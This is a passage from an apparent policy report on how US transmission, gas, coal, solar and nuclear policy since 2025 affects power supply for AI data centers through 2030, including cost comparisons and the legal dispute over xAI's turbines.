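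By late 2026, regions were still filing their plans for following the rule, and no lines had yet come from it. PJM and California's operator filed in December 2025, and most other regions filed in June 2026. New England has until June 2027 to file. MISO has asked to start its new planning process in June 2028, according to the *FERC Docket Tracker* maintained by ACEG, a group that campaigns for more transmission. The rule allows three years to choose projects, so MISO might not select its first lines under it until mid-2031.

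The rule may not last in its present form. A federal appeals court heard challenges to it on September 15, 2026, but had not ruled as of the latest status update in Harvard EELP's *Regional Transmission Planning Rule*. Some challengers want the court to cancel or narrow the rule, while others argue that it doesn't go far enough.

### Federal approval of lines that states refuse

Congress gave FERC limited power in 2005 to approve transmission lines that states delay, and in 2021 it clarified that this includes lines a state has rejected. FERC can use the power only inside a National Interest Electric Transmission Corridor, an area the Energy Department designates because of congestion or a shortage of line capacity. A developer can apply to FERC if a state rejects a line there or takes more than a year to decide.

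The Department of Energy began looking for corridors in December 2023 and had three candidates a year later. It dropped all three on August 12, 2026. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said they served a "climate-alarmist agenda". The department's *National Interest Electric Transmission Corridor Designation Process* gives more practical reasons, including public opposition, lost funding and a lack of developers who wanted to use FERC's authority.

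No line has been built with this authority in more than 20 years. As introduced, the Senate bill that became BAAJA would abolish the corridors and let FERC directly approve lines that serve the public interest (DiGangi, 2026, *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting*). A developer would still have to plan the route, apply and build, so a line started under the new law is unlikely to open by 2030.

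### Speed to Power and federal loans

The Energy Department launched Speed to Power in September 2025 to get large grid projects built faster. A year later, it chose 31 projects in 26 states for $1.9 billion in grants, with the recipients adding $3.35 billion. They plan to rebuild or rewire more than 1,500 miles of line and install devices that increase capacity across nearly 21,000 miles. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Speed to Power Investments Across 26 States* (2026) puts the total gain at more than 23 GW.

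That is a forecast, and it doesn't mean the grid could serve 23 GW of new data centers. Power often crosses several lines on its way to a customer, so adding up the gains on each line can count the same power more than once. A line also needs a power plant with spare output at the other end.

The Department of Energy has lent far more money than it has given in grants. The table combines a list in its *Energy Secretary Announces Cancellation of Three Proposed National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors* (2026) with an offer the department made in November.

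| Date | Borrower | Amount | Grid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AEP Transmission | $1.6 billion guarantee | Nearly 5,000 miles rewired or rebuilt in five states |
| February 2026 | Georgia Power and Alabama Power | $26.5 billion, including power plants | More than 1,300 miles of line and grid improvements |
| July 2026 | AEP Texas | Up to $3.26 billion | About 100 projects covering 2,800 miles |
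| November 2026 | Wyoming Intertie | Up to $2.8 billion, conditional | A 106-mile link between the eastern and western grids |

Cheaper borrowing mainly lowers customers' bills. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes Loan to AEP Texas* (2026), the loan will save more than a million customers about $685 million over 30 years, or less than $23 a year each. Large utilities can usually borrow elsewhere and recover the cost from customers, so they would probably have built many of these projects anyway.

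A loan matters more to an independent developer with no customers of its own. One such company, Grid United, is developing the Wyoming Intertie, which would carry 1.8 GW according to *DOE Offers $2.8B Conditional Loan for 1.8-GW Wyoming Link* (Patel, 2026). But the Department of Energy can withdraw a conditional offer, as it did in July 2025 with a $4.9 billion guarantee for Grain Belt Express, a planned line from Kansas through Missouri to Illinois.

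### How much a faster permit could save in Texas

Texas is building its first 765-kilovolt (kV) transmission lines; its highest-voltage existing lines run at 345 kV. At the same current, a 765 kV line carries about 2.2 times as much power as a 345 kV line. If both lines carry the same power through similar wires, the 765 kV line loses about a fifth as much energy as heat, because it needs less current and losses rise with the square of the current. The state's utility commission accepted that the higher voltage could cost 22 percent more, according to Focus Daily News' *PUCT Approves Plan for the First Extra High Voltage Transmission Lines*.

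The first of these lines will serve the Permian Basin, an oil and gas region in West Texas where data center developers also want power. Governor Greg Abbott signed the law requiring a plan for the region in June 2023. The commission approved the plan in September 2024, chose a voltage of 765 kV in April 2025, and approved the first two lines on August 28, 2026. They will cover 424 miles and cost nearly $3.95 billion, according to WBAP's *Texas Regulators Approve 424 Miles Of Power Lines Despite Calls To Wait* (2026).

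Permission to build therefore came 38 months after the law. Texas normally gives its commission 180 days to decide on an application, so even an instant decision would have saved only about six months. Most of the time went into planning, choosing the voltage and preparing routes. The federal reforms would have saved little, because FERC doesn't approve the routes of Texas lines and most of the land is private.

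The same six months would be a small part of the schedule for the next lines. In July 2025, four utilities proposed a $9.4 billion eastern backbone, with service expected between 2030 and 2032 (ERCOT's *Texas 765-kV-STEP Eastern Backbone Project* (2025)), so six months is 7 to 11 percent of the time from proposal to completion. Saving six months could still mean that a line opens before 2031. A $1.8 billion addition in Central Texas is expected to enter service on June 30, 2031 (ERCOT's *LCRA TSC and CEHE Euclid 765 kV Substation and Transmission Line Addition* (2026)), and saving six months would move that date to the last days of 2030.

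### Getting more from existing lines

Crews can replace a transmission line's steel-cored wires with wires that have a lighter composite core. The new wires sag less when hot, so they can carry up to about twice the current on the same towers. The utility AEP rewired about 240 circuit-miles this way in the Lower Rio Grande Valley of Texas, finishing in 2015, and roughly doubled the capacity while the line stayed in service. Rewiring usually needs no new land, though older towers and substations may need upgrades.

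A power flow controller redirects power by changing a line's impedance. In the earlier example, a controller that made the two lines share the flow equally would raise the total they could carry from 600 MW to 800 MW. In Britain, National Grid installed these devices on five circuits in northern England and made room for about 1.5 GW more.

Utilities traditionally limit the power on a line to a fixed rating that assumes hot weather and little wind. Sensors let them raise the rating when the wires are cooler. The Pennsylvania utility PPL began using these sensors in 2022 on some of its most congested lines and gained almost 20 percent in capacity on average. It spent less than $1 million, while rebuilding the lines would have cost about $50 million. The gains are smallest on hot, still afternoons, when demand is often highest, so they suit a data center with non-firm service better than one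 that needs guaranteed power.

Utilities have little financial reason to choose the cheaper option. Regulators let them earn a return on what they invest. At 10 percent a year, a $50 million rebuild would earn $5 million in its first year, while $1 million of sensors would earn $100,000. Customers pay the costs of congestion, so the utility usually gains nothing by reducing it.

FERC has tried to change this with rules. In 2021, it ordered that line ratings reflect air temperature starting in July 2025, but several grid operators got more time. The Department of Energy reports that MISO's market monitor estimated the region missed $270 million of savings in 2023 by not using temperature-based and emergency ratings. Order 1920 also requires planners to consider several of these technologies, but this will have no effect until the new planning starts.

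### Objections from landowners, states and customers

Landowners told the Texas commission that the lines would harm their land and wildlife, and some said the utility Oncor had given them too little time to contest its applications (Nogueras Ramos (2026), *PUC approves two statewide transmission lines*). The commission postponed a decision on a third line, through South Texas. State senator Kevin Sparks wants the commission to delay all further 765 kV lines until the legislature has reviewed the plan.

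The strongest objection to the new lines in Texas is that the state may not need all of them. In August, administrative judges recommended rejecting another route to the Permian Basin because the utilities hadn't shown a need for it, according to San Saba News' *PUC Approves Dinosaur and Drill Hole 765kV CCN Applications*. Grid managers reply that Texas needs more transmission to keep up with demand. But the statewide program and its related upgrades will cost about $33 billion to build, and if developers build only a fraction of the data centers they have proposed, other customers could end up paying for lines that carry much less power than planned.

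Regulators in North Dakota, Montana, Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas made a similar argument to FERC in July 2025, saying that MISO had overstated the benefits of its $21.8 billion plan and would charge their customers unfairly. A line's costs are fairly certain, but its estimated benefits depend on forecasts of fuel prices, demand and new power plants over decades.

Investment in transmission can relieve congestion, but it can also be expensive. Congestion around Houston fell sharply in 2023 after utilities finished several upgrades. New England's heavy investment also left it with very little congestion, but its customers paid about $22 per megawatt-hour for transmission that year, more than twice the average in other organized markets. The region's outside market monitor thought more lines were unlikely to pay for themselves soon.

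### Which lines can open before the end of 2030

| Line or plan | Estimated cost | Expected service |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades south of Dallas for new large loads | $1.2 billion as proposed, $2.9 billion as ERCOT recommended | December 2028 as proposed |
| MISO's first long-range plan, 18 projects | $10.3 billion | 2028 to 2030 |
| New York's 90-mile downstate line | $3.3 billion | 2030 |
| Texas eastern backbone | $9.4 billion | 2030 to 2032 |
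| MISO's second long-range plan | $21.8 billion | 2032 to 2034 |

The Dallas project could help data centers most directly because, according to ERCOT (2026), Oncor proposed it to serve specific new loads. MISO approved its first plan in July 2022, so those projects have had a head start. New York regulators approved their state's line only in September 2026 (Walton, *New York regulators approve 90-mile transmission line*, 2026), which leaves little room for delay.

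The first two Permian Basin lines could also open by the end of 2030. If construction takes 39 months, as it did for New England Clean Energy Connect, Oncor would have to start by about the end of September 2027. That leaves 13 months from the commission's approval to secure land across many counties, and a lawsuit or a late transformer could delay the opening into 2031. Texas has kept to a similar schedule before. It finished about 3,600 miles of lines for wind power in early 2014, about five and a half years after choosing the plan.

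For a utility that starts in 2027, rewiring is a more realistic way to add capacity by 2030 than a new long-distance line.

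## Government action on gas, coal, solar and battery power

A region short of transmission lines has to meet most of its extra demand with power plants close to its customers until new lines open. Gas turbines, solar and wind farms, and batteries can add power within about four years, and owners can delay retiring old plants. Since January 2025, the federal government has eased the rules for gas and ordered old coal plants to stay open. It has also made wind and solar farms harder to build, although solar adds more capacity each year than any other source.

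### How much capacity each source adds

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, reported that companies added 53 GW of generating and storage capacity in 2025, the most since 2002. As of early 2026, developers planned to add 86 GW that year.

| Source | Added in 2025 | Planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 27 GW | 43.4 GW |
| Batteries | 15 GW | 24 GW |
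| Wind, gas and others | 11 GW | 18.6 GW, including 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas |
| Total | 53 GW | 86 GW |

Developers usually finish less than they plan. At the start of 2025, they expected to add about 63 GW that year but completed 10 GW less.

These totals also overstate how much the plants can supply when the grid is strained. PJM's accreditation ratings estimate the share of each source's capacity that will be available at those times. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 study from a Washington think tank, lists the ratings as 84 percent for coal, 78 percent for gas, 34 percent for onshore wind and 13 percent for solar. With these ratings applied and batteries counted at half their rated output, the 86 GW planned for 2026 shrinks to about 27 GW. Solar would provide 5.6 GW of that and gas 4.9 GW, even though developers planned seven times as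 much solar as gas. Solar counts for more in regions where demand peaks on summer afternoons.

CSIS cites EIA data showing nearly 30 GW of new gas plants due by 2030, and a broader S&P survey of projects totaling more than 70 GW. Turbine backlogs will limit how many of these plants open by 2030.

### The air permit for a gas plant

A data center with its own gas turbines may avoid the wait for a grid connection, but it needs an air permit. The Clean Air Act's New Source Review program requires a company to get the permit before it starts building a new source of pollution. State or local agencies issue most of these permits under federal rules.

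The developer first calculates the plant's "potential to emit", the pollution it would release if it ran at full power all year. For most simple gas turbine plants, 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant makes the site a major source. The threshold is 100 tons for larger plants that also use steam, and lower still in some areas with dirty air. The developer of a major source must install the best available pollution controls and model the plant's effect on local air. The public can comment, and the agency has a year to decide once the application is complete.

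A developer can avoid the major permit by accepting a legal limit on emissions, for example by agreeing to run backup generators for only a few hundred hours a year. In December 2025, EPA posted its guidance on these limits to a web page for data center developers and offered to advise permitting agencies case by case, according to TechInformed.

### What EPA has changed

EPA's main change came in September 2025, when it said a company could put up a building's foundations, steel frame and outer walls before getting an air permit. The company still couldn't install turbines, their foundations or related piping, according to *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Walker.

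On May 11, 2026, EPA (2026) proposed a rule that would also allow some cement pads, wiring and piping that don't emit pollution. Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* explains that the proposal doesn't change the requirements for the polluting equipment. EPA had planned to finish the rule by September 2026, but it published the proposal about four months late.

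If an air permit takes 12 months, a developer that starts construction without waiting for it can finish the building up to 12 months sooner. As with the faster permits in the first section's example, the site won't open any sooner if it is still waiting for turbines. The change helps most when a company already has turbines or can rent them.

A company that has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a building will also press harder for its permit, and a state agency may find it harder to refuse. EPA says the early work doesn't harm health or the environment. That is true of building a concrete wall, but it doesn't address the added pressure on the agency to approve the permit.

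EPA has also tried to speed up operating permits, which large polluters need in addition to the construction permit. In May 2026, it told its regional offices that they don't have to use the full 45 days allowed for reviewing one, which can save a few weeks at most. According to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process*, the public's 60 days to object still start only after the full 45 days, even if the review finishes early.

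### xAI's turbines around Memphis

xAI, now part of SpaceX, has shown how fast a company can get power from turbines on trailers, and how much legal risk it takes by running them without a permit. The power it brought to its first Memphis data center came from rented turbines. Environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines there in the spring of 2025. That July, the county issued a permit for 15.

xAI put a power plant for its second data center, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators told the company in July 2025 that it didn't need a permit because the plant's gas turbines were mobile and would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights group, said in a lawsuit that the site had at least 27 turbines by April 2026, with a combined capacity of 495 MW (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). By June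 the number had reached 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

The NAACP says the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. That is about 63 tons each, so four of them would pass the 250-ton threshold. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The larger number of turbines explains only part of the increase, since 57 turbines would emit about 3,600 tons at the earlier rate. Residents have also sued over noise, which they say disrupts their sleep and lowers their home values.

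Catalytic controls can often remove about 90 percent of a turbine's nitrogen oxides, which would cut the 27 turbines' emissions to about 170 tons, based on the NAACP's figures. The dispute is therefore partly about whether xAI could have installed cleaner turbines from the start without losing much time.

EPA ruled in January 2026 that turbines like these need permits before they run. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, says thermal drone footage shows unpermitted turbines operating nearly two weeks after the ruling. Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines on March 10, three weeks after a public hearing. Opponents appealed in April, arguing that the permit relied on faulty pollution data, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The NAACP filed its federal lawsuit the same month.

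The Justice Department supported xAI and asked the court to end the case, but the court refused on October 19, 2026. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also refused to dismiss it. She ruled that the turbines aren't exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state's assurance to xAI doesn't bind the court. The court has not yet decided on any penalty.

Even a large penalty might cost less than waiting. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation per turbine, the maximum penalty for 27 turbines would be about $3.4 million a day. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, delaying a 495 MW site would cost about $7.4 million a day. A penalty of this size wouldn't deter a company that would lose that much from a delay, but an order to shut down the turbines could.

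### Emergency orders for old power plants

Keeping an old plant open avoids most of the wait for new equipment. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a plant to operate during a war or an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of generation. The Energy Department traditionally used this authority for short crises. Since May 2025, it has also used repeated 90-day orders to stop plants from retiring.

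The table combines capacity and output figures from Utility Dive's *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?* (2026) with POWER magazine's figure for Eddystone's capacity. Most of the output figures run through March 2026.

| Plant | Capacity | Output as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell, Michigan | 1,420 MW | 46%, down from about 66% |
| Schahfer Units 17 and 18, Indiana | 847 MW | 17%, down from 24% |
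| Eddystone Units 3 and 4, Pennsylvania | 760 MW | 0.5%, about the same as before |
| Centralia Unit 2, Washington | 730 MW | None by late April |
| Stanton Unit 1, Florida | 465 MW | First ordered to stay available in June 2026 |
| Craig Unit 1, Colorado | 446 MW | Ran for about two weeks in April |
| Culley Unit 2, Indiana | 104 MW | 14%, down from about 22% |

The seven plants total about 4.8 GW. All burn coal except Eddystone, which burns oil and gas. Five of them together produced 65 percent less electricity in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, an average of about 700 MW.

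One reason the plants run less is that their owners had stopped investing in them. CenterPoint told the department that repairs at Culley would cost up to $20.5 million and take the unit offline for 14 weeks. Schahfer's units were also offline for repairs in the spring of 2026.

A plant that produces little power can still be useful, since it may be needed only when supplies are tight. Craig ran in April because the regional grid operator had warned of tight conditions. Howland (2026), in *DOE emergency orders are incurring additional costs. What are the benefits?*, reports that some of the plants may have helped reliability. But a plant that is broken or takes too long to start can't help in an emergency.

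### What the orders cost customers

Wannier, Baskin and colleagues (2026) estimated the net cost of keeping each plant open in *Unpacking the Cost of 202(c) Orders*, written for the Sierra Club, an environmental group that is fighting the orders in court. They subtracted what each plant earned by selling power from the total cost of keeping it open. For Campbell in 2025, that was $290 million minus $155 million, or $135 million over 223 days. This is about $605,000 a day, or $426 per megawatt of capacity per day. PJM's cap on capacity prices is $333, so Campbell is an expensive reserve.

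The Campbell figure includes part of the plant's original cost that the owner hadn't yet recovered. Michigan customers might have had to pay some of that anyway, so the estimate probably overstates the extra cost to the country. But IEEFA, a research institute that favors a move away from fossil fuels, separately found at least $300 million in extra costs from the orders by mid-May 2026, rising by more than $30 million a month. *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (Daly, 2026) reports that the Sierra Club's total for all the plants had passed $600 million by November.

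Customers across a wide area pay these costs. FERC let Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, charge customers in 11 states, and PJM spreads Eddystone's costs across its whole region.

The Sierra Club estimated the cost of all seven plants at about $550 million a year. A 100 MW data center loses about as much by opening a year late, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If the old plants let even a few large data centers open sooner, the AI companies could afford the entire cost, but the orders don't require them to pay it.

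### The court ruling against the orders

On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* that the first Campbell order was unlawful. The judges held that section 202(c) is a last resort for serious shortages that call for immediate federal action. States are responsible for planning their own power supply. Michigan regulators and the grid operator MISO had approved Campbell's closure after finding that new sources would more than replace it.

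The Energy Department asked the full court to rehear the case and, on November 13, issued a seventh order for Campbell anyway. The order runs through February 12, 2027 (Department of Energy, *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders*, 2026). The owner says it has already spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, 2026).

The ruling threatens orders that stop power plants from retiring far more than the short orders that grid operators request. In October 2026, for example, PJM asked for and received four days of emergency authority, including permission to call on backup generators as a last resort.

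### Can old coal plants help data centers?

When a coal plant closes, new plants have to replace its output before they can serve new customers. CSIS argues that delaying closures therefore frees new plants to supply data centers. This is the strongest argument for keeping old plants open, and it applies even to the Campbell plant in Michigan. If the state has already built Campbell's replacement, it has extra capacity as long as Campbell also runs.

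But a data center needs power for decades, and the orders last 90 days. A utility can't safely promise firm service from a plant that a court may allow to close next spring. The appeals court also warned that frequent federal intervention would "threaten the stability of the energy market" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). Investors may hesitate to build a new plant if the government can keep older competitors open.

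Voluntary delays in closing coal plants could matter more. The United States had 188 GW of coal plants at the end of 2024, and CSIS found that several large utilities had already postponed closures because of rising demand. EPA has repealed limits on greenhouse gases from coal and gas plants, and in June 2026 the administration announced nearly $700 million to support coal plants and exports. These measures improve the finances of plants whose owners want to keep them open, but more than two-thirds of the coal fleet is at least 40 years old and will still need replacing eventually.

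### Tax deadlines for solar, wind and batteries

The tax law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, set early deadlines for solar and wind farms to qualify for federal tax credits. The credit is typically worth either 30 percent of a project's cost or about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for ten years.

| Project | Deadline to qualify for the credit |
|---|---|
| Solar or wind, construction started in 2025 | Generally in operation by the end of 2029 |
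| Solar or wind, construction started by July 4, 2026 | Generally in operation by the end of 2030 |
| Solar or wind, construction started after July 4, 2026 | In operation by the end of 2027 |
| Batteries | Construction started by the end of 2033 for the full credit |

In August 2025, the Treasury made the start date harder to meet by requiring larger projects to begin significant physical work, rather than just spend 5 percent of their cost. Battery projects keep the credit for longer, but those started in 2026 or later must limit parts from China and some other countries.

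The deadlines may have increased construction before 2030 by pushing developers to start early. A solar farm that started in June 2026 can open as late as December 2030 and still receive the credit, but one that starts in January 2027 and takes two years to build will miss it. Much of the law's effect on capacity will therefore come after 2030.

Most estimates of the loss run to 2035. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that the law would cut the clean power capacity built from 2025 through 2035 by 53 to 59 percent. Princeton University's REPEAT Project estimated a loss of about 300 GW of wind and solar over a similar period. Both estimates came out in July 2025, before forecasts of data center demand rose further. Higher demand could make more projects profitable without the credit.

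### Interior Department reviews and stop-work orders

In July 2025, the Interior Department began requiring its Secretary's office to review nearly every departmental decision on wind and solar projects, from leases to wildlife consultations. This can delay even a project on private land, for example if its power line crosses federal land. In October 2025, the department canceled the joint environmental review of Esmeralda 7, a group of solar projects in Nevada with a planned capacity of 6.2 GW. The developers could still apply separately, so some of that capacity may yet be built.

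The department also stopped work on offshore wind farms already under construction. It halted Empire Wind, off New York, for about a month in the spring of 2025. In August it halted Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, which was about 80 percent complete. A judge let work resume a month later. On December 22, 2025, the department suspended five projects, citing national security.

Those five projects total about 5.8 GW, more than all the old plants under emergency orders. The largest, at 2.6 GW, will supply Virginia, the country's biggest data center market. Judges had let all five resume by early February 2026, so the halts directly delayed them by only weeks. The halts may do more damage by discouraging lenders from financing new wind farms. The new permitting law's limits on revoking permits should reduce that risk for future projects.

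The administration says the grid needs plants that can run in any weather, and PJM's low ratings for solar and wind support part of that argument. But batteries can store solar power for the evening, and a new gas plant may not be ready until 2030. Holding back solar in favor of gas will leave less power for data centers until the new gas plants are running.

### The cheapest power when waiting is expensive

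*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to power an AI data center at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. Its main example is a data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a peak demand of about 131 MW. Each off-grid design must meet the full demand in at least 99 percent of hours.

| Design | Time until power |
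|---|---|
| Off-grid solar and batteries, alternating current (AC) | 2 years |
| Off-grid solar and batteries, direct current (DC) | 2 years |
| Off-grid gas plant with diesel backup | About 4 years, or 3 in a faster case |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state |

Solar panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, while the grid and most buildings use alternating current. An all-DC site doesn't need inverters to convert between them, so it loses less energy. This made the DC design 18 percent cheaper than the AC one on average, a saving of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. In West Texas, DC power cost 27 cents and AC power 33 cents.

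The researchers first compared the cost of the electricity alone. The grid was usually cheapest. Gas generally beat solar for large sites, because big gas plants are much cheaper per unit of power than small ones. They then added the value of the computing that a company loses while it waits:

adjusted cost = (cost of the power system + value of computing lost before opening) ÷ electricity delivered

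All the amounts are discounted by 7 percent a year, so costs and electricity in later years count for less. The researchers valued the lost computing at $2.40 per chip-hour, the market price for renting an H100. One year of waiting therefore costs:

100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.40 = $2.1 billion

If the site draws 100 MW on average, it uses about 0.88 billion kilowatt-hours a year. After discounting, 25 years of electricity count as about 12 years' worth, or 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours. Each year of waiting therefore adds about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour ($2.1 billion divided by 10.5 billion), which is several times the price of industrial power in much of the country.

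With this adjustment, DC solar was the cheapest design in 85 percent of locations and the grid in the other 15 percent. If gas plants were ready in three years instead of four, solar was cheapest in 55 percent of locations, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent. Gas did best in cloudier areas with slow grid connections, such as the upper Midwest and the Appalachians. The grid remained cheapest in places such as East Texas, where power costs less than 6 cents and a connection takes about three years.

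By the same reasoning, losing the solar tax credit matters less to AI companies than to other buyers. A 30 percent credit would cut the 27-cent cost in West Texas by at most about 8 cents, which is less than an AI company would lose by waiting six months.

### How far the solar result holds

The result depends most on the value of a chip-hour. At the median location, solar is a better choice than the grid only if a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61. In the model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, delay costs only about 81 cents per chip-hour for this site. At that value, the grid would be the better choice in most locations, and solar would be better mainly in the sunniest regions.

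The two estimates differ partly because rental income has to pay for the chips. A company that expects a delay can postpone buying them, so it loses only the profit, not all the rental income. Newkirk and colleagues reply that $2.40 is probably too low for a company training a leading AI model, and that newer chips do more computing with the same power. Both points are reasonable, but they apply best to a company that already has its chips and can't use them elsewhere.

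The 85 percent is also a share of locations, not of planned data centers. Grid power is the better option in Georgia and East Texas, which are both attractive to developers.

The researchers based grid delays on how long new power plants wait, because comparable data for large customers don't exist. Non-firm service could get a data center onto the grid much sooner. The four-year figure for gas assumes a new plant with newly ordered turbines, while on-site power typically takes one to two years. A company that can find turbines to rent, as xAI did, may do better with gas than with solar.

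The study assumes that developers can get land without delay. Solar panels typically average 25 percent of their maximum output, so supplying an average of 100 MW takes at least 400 MW of panels. At the study's allowance of 4.17 acres per megawatt, those panels need about 1,700 acres, before adding more for cloudy weather. Supplying an average of 1 GW would take at least 26 square miles. By comparison, SB Energy's planned 10 GW campus in Ohio, which relies mainly on gas, has a little over 1,000 acres of private land. Large solar sites therefore suit the open land of the Southwest much better than northern Virginia. They can also face the same zoning disputes as data centers.

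Some of the protective equipment for large DC systems isn't yet on the market, and most electricians have trained on AC. Batteries are easier to buy, but a site drawing 1 GW through a 14-hour winter night needs at least 14 gigawatt-hours of storage. That is nearly a quarter of all the battery storage added in the United States in 2025, assuming each battery could run for four hours. Tariffs or limits on Chinese parts could slow deliveries further.

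**Weather.** The cost of solar and battery power depends more on the longest cloudy spell than on the year's total sunshine. Newkirk and colleagues compared a dry site in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that gets about the same annual sunlight. Power cost 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site. A few gas generators for the worst days could reduce the number of panels and batteries needed, but the developer would then also need an air permit and a fuel supply.

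## Support for nuclear power

Nuclear reactors run in almost any weather and need far less land than solar panels. American reactors produce about 92 percent of their maximum output over a year, which suits data centers' nearly constant demand for power. Since May 2025, the Trump administration has ordered faster licensing, authorized private test reactors and offered loans, but because reactors take so long to build, most of the nuclear power it can add by the end of 2030 will come from decades-old plants.

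| Route | Work required | Earliest power |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a closed reactor | Repairs, fuel, staff and approval to operate again | Around the end of 2026 |
| Raise the output of a running reactor | Safety analysis, approval and often new turbines | Some by 2029, more in the early 2030s |
| Build a small reactor, up to about 350 MW | Approval of a new design, often a new type of fuel, and construction | About 2030 |
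| Build a large reactor, about 1,100 MW | A license and many years of construction | Early to mid-2030s |

### How the government licenses a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, licenses commercial reactors. After a company applies, NRC staff check that the application is complete and study the reactor's safety and environmental effects. An independent group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, examines the safety case. People who live nearby can challenge specific parts of the application at a hearing. The commission then decides whether to issue the license, and its inspectors check the work during construction.

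A company can apply for permission to build and run a reactor in one step or two. Under Part 50 of the NRC's rules, it gets a construction permit first and applies for an operating license while it builds. This lets it start building sooner, but it may have to change the plant later. Under Part 52, it applies for a single license to build and operate, so it has to finish more of the design beforehand. Part 53, which the NRC (2026) completed in March 2026, is a more flexible alternative for reactors that differ from today's water-cooled ones.

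### The four orders of May 23, 2025

Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power on the same day. Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), requires the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within 12. These deadlines pause only if the applicant fails to do its part. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so the order also caps those fees to discourage long reviews.

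Two other orders rely on agencies that can authorize some reactors without the NRC. Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), covers test reactors that don't produce commercial power. Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), covers reactors on military bases and at Energy Department sites. The fourth, Executive Order 14302, *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025), sets construction targets and gives nuclear projects priority for federal loans.

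| Order | Main target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14299 | A reactor to power AI or other needs at an Energy Department site by November 2027, and an Army reactor by September 30, 2028 | Deadlines still ahead |
| 14300 | New NRC rules by November 23, 2026 | Missed, with major rules still unfinished |
| 14301 | Chain reactions in three pilot reactors by July 4, 2026 | Met, with four reactors |
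| 14302 | 5 GW of extra output from existing reactors, and ten large reactors under construction by 2030 | Deadline still ahead |

Order 14299 directs the Energy Department to authorize privately funded reactors that power AI data centers on its land. But Order 14301 bases the department's authority over test reactors on the fact that they don't produce commercial power. If a company's reactor sells electricity to a private data center, opponents could argue that it needs an NRC license even on federal land.

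### How the new rules stood in late 2026

The NRC had finished only 5 of 27 planned rules by May 2026. In September, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the work would continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). He said the agency was getting closer to deciding within 18 months but would take longer if safety required it.

Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a tracker last updated on September 1, gives February 26, 2027, as the expected date for the main rule on reactor licensing, oversight and siting. It lists January 26 for the microreactor rule and February 8 for the environmental review rule. A company that applies before then can still get a faster review but can't be sure which rules will apply to its whole project.

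The biggest change to the schedule so far is a rule the NRC completed in October, under which a hearing starts soon after officials accept a challenge rather than after the staff finish their technical review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the agency aims to finish most hearings in about a year. If an 18-month review and a 12-month hearing run at the same time, the decision comes after 18 months instead of 30.

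In November, the NRC also narrowed the advisory committee's work to new designs and important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Another NRC rule lets a company applying for a commercial license rely on an Energy or Defense Department authorization of the same design. The company must still show that any changes, including a new site, meet the NRC's requirements.

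### What the pilot reactors achieved

A reactor reaches criticality when its nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, Valar Atomics' Ward 250 and Deployable Energy's Unity all did so in June 2026, and Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X followed on July 4, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Aalo reached criticality eight months after breaking ground.

The department described the tests of Mark-0, Ward 250 and Aalo-X as "zero-power" demonstrations. At zero power, a reactor produces too little heat to drive a turbine. These tests confirm that the fuel and controls behave as designers predicted, but not that the cooling system can handle the heat produced at full power or that the plant can run for months.

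The pilots show that an agency can authorize a small experimental reactor quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that companies can build power plants quickly. The NRC will also still have a lot to review in a design that has been tested only at zero power.

### Restarting closed reactors

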